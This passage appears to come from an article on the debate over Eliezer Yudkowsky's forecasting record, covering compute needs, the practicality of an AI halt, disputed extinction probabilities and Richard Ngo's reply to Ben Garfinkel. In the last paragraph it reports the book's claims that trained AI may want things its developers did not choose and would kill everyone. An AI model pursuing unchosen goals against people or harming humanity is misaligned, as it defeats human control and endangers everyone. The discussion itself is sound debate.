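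Correcting Yudkowsky's mistake about computing power makes the international halt he now proposes more practical. The MIRI employee conceded that he had underestimated how much computing advanced AI would need and overestimated the importance of recursive self-improvement. In an interview with the science journalist Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky doubted that any reasonable law could delay AI for very long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous". If ten people in a basement could build a superintelligence, he would have been right, and MIRI's present call for a halt would be hopeless. But governments can find a data centre that uses as much power as a city much more easily than they can find a basement.

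### Judging the arguments themselves

Several readers thought Garfinkel should have answered Yudkowsky's arguments instead of examining his track record. Garfinkel agreed that a track record is of little use to people who have studied the debate closely, but his post was meant for people who have read a little and still rely on cues about whom to believe. One commenter described how even people who read both sides' arguments adopt Yudkowsky's view of their relative strength, because he is so confident and hints at reasoning he has not written down.

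The exact probability that AI will kill everyone matters to anyone deciding where to give money. One participant had heard secondhand that Yudkowsky put it at 99.99 per cent. At that probability, work to prevent a pandemic from wiping out humanity makes a difference in only one future out of 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest. Someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent would value the same work 5,000 times as highly. Others thought Yudkowsky's real estimate was nearer 95 per cent, which would still leave a tenfold gap.

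Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought Garfinkel had drawn the wrong lesson. He would rely heavily on Yudkowsky to decide which ideas to take seriously, but would discount his numbers. In a new field, he wrote, a mixed track record is "the price of entry", and many people have clean records only because they never made a large claim. Garfinkel answered that the first person to see a danger may not be the best judge of its size. For example, somebody who said in 2020 that there was a 50 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years may still have been overconfident, even though most people raised their own estimates after Russia invaded Ukraine. Those estimates stayed much closer to zero than to 50.

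Ngo and Garfinkel could both be right, and their points apply to different parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book claims that because developers train their systems, they cannot choose what the systems will want. Researchers can investigate that claim in existing AI, which Yudkowsky could not do in 2000, so his early forecasts have almost no bearing on it. They matter more for the book's further claim that such a system would kill everyone, because nobody has been able to test such a machine and the reader has to decide how far to trust his reasoning about it.
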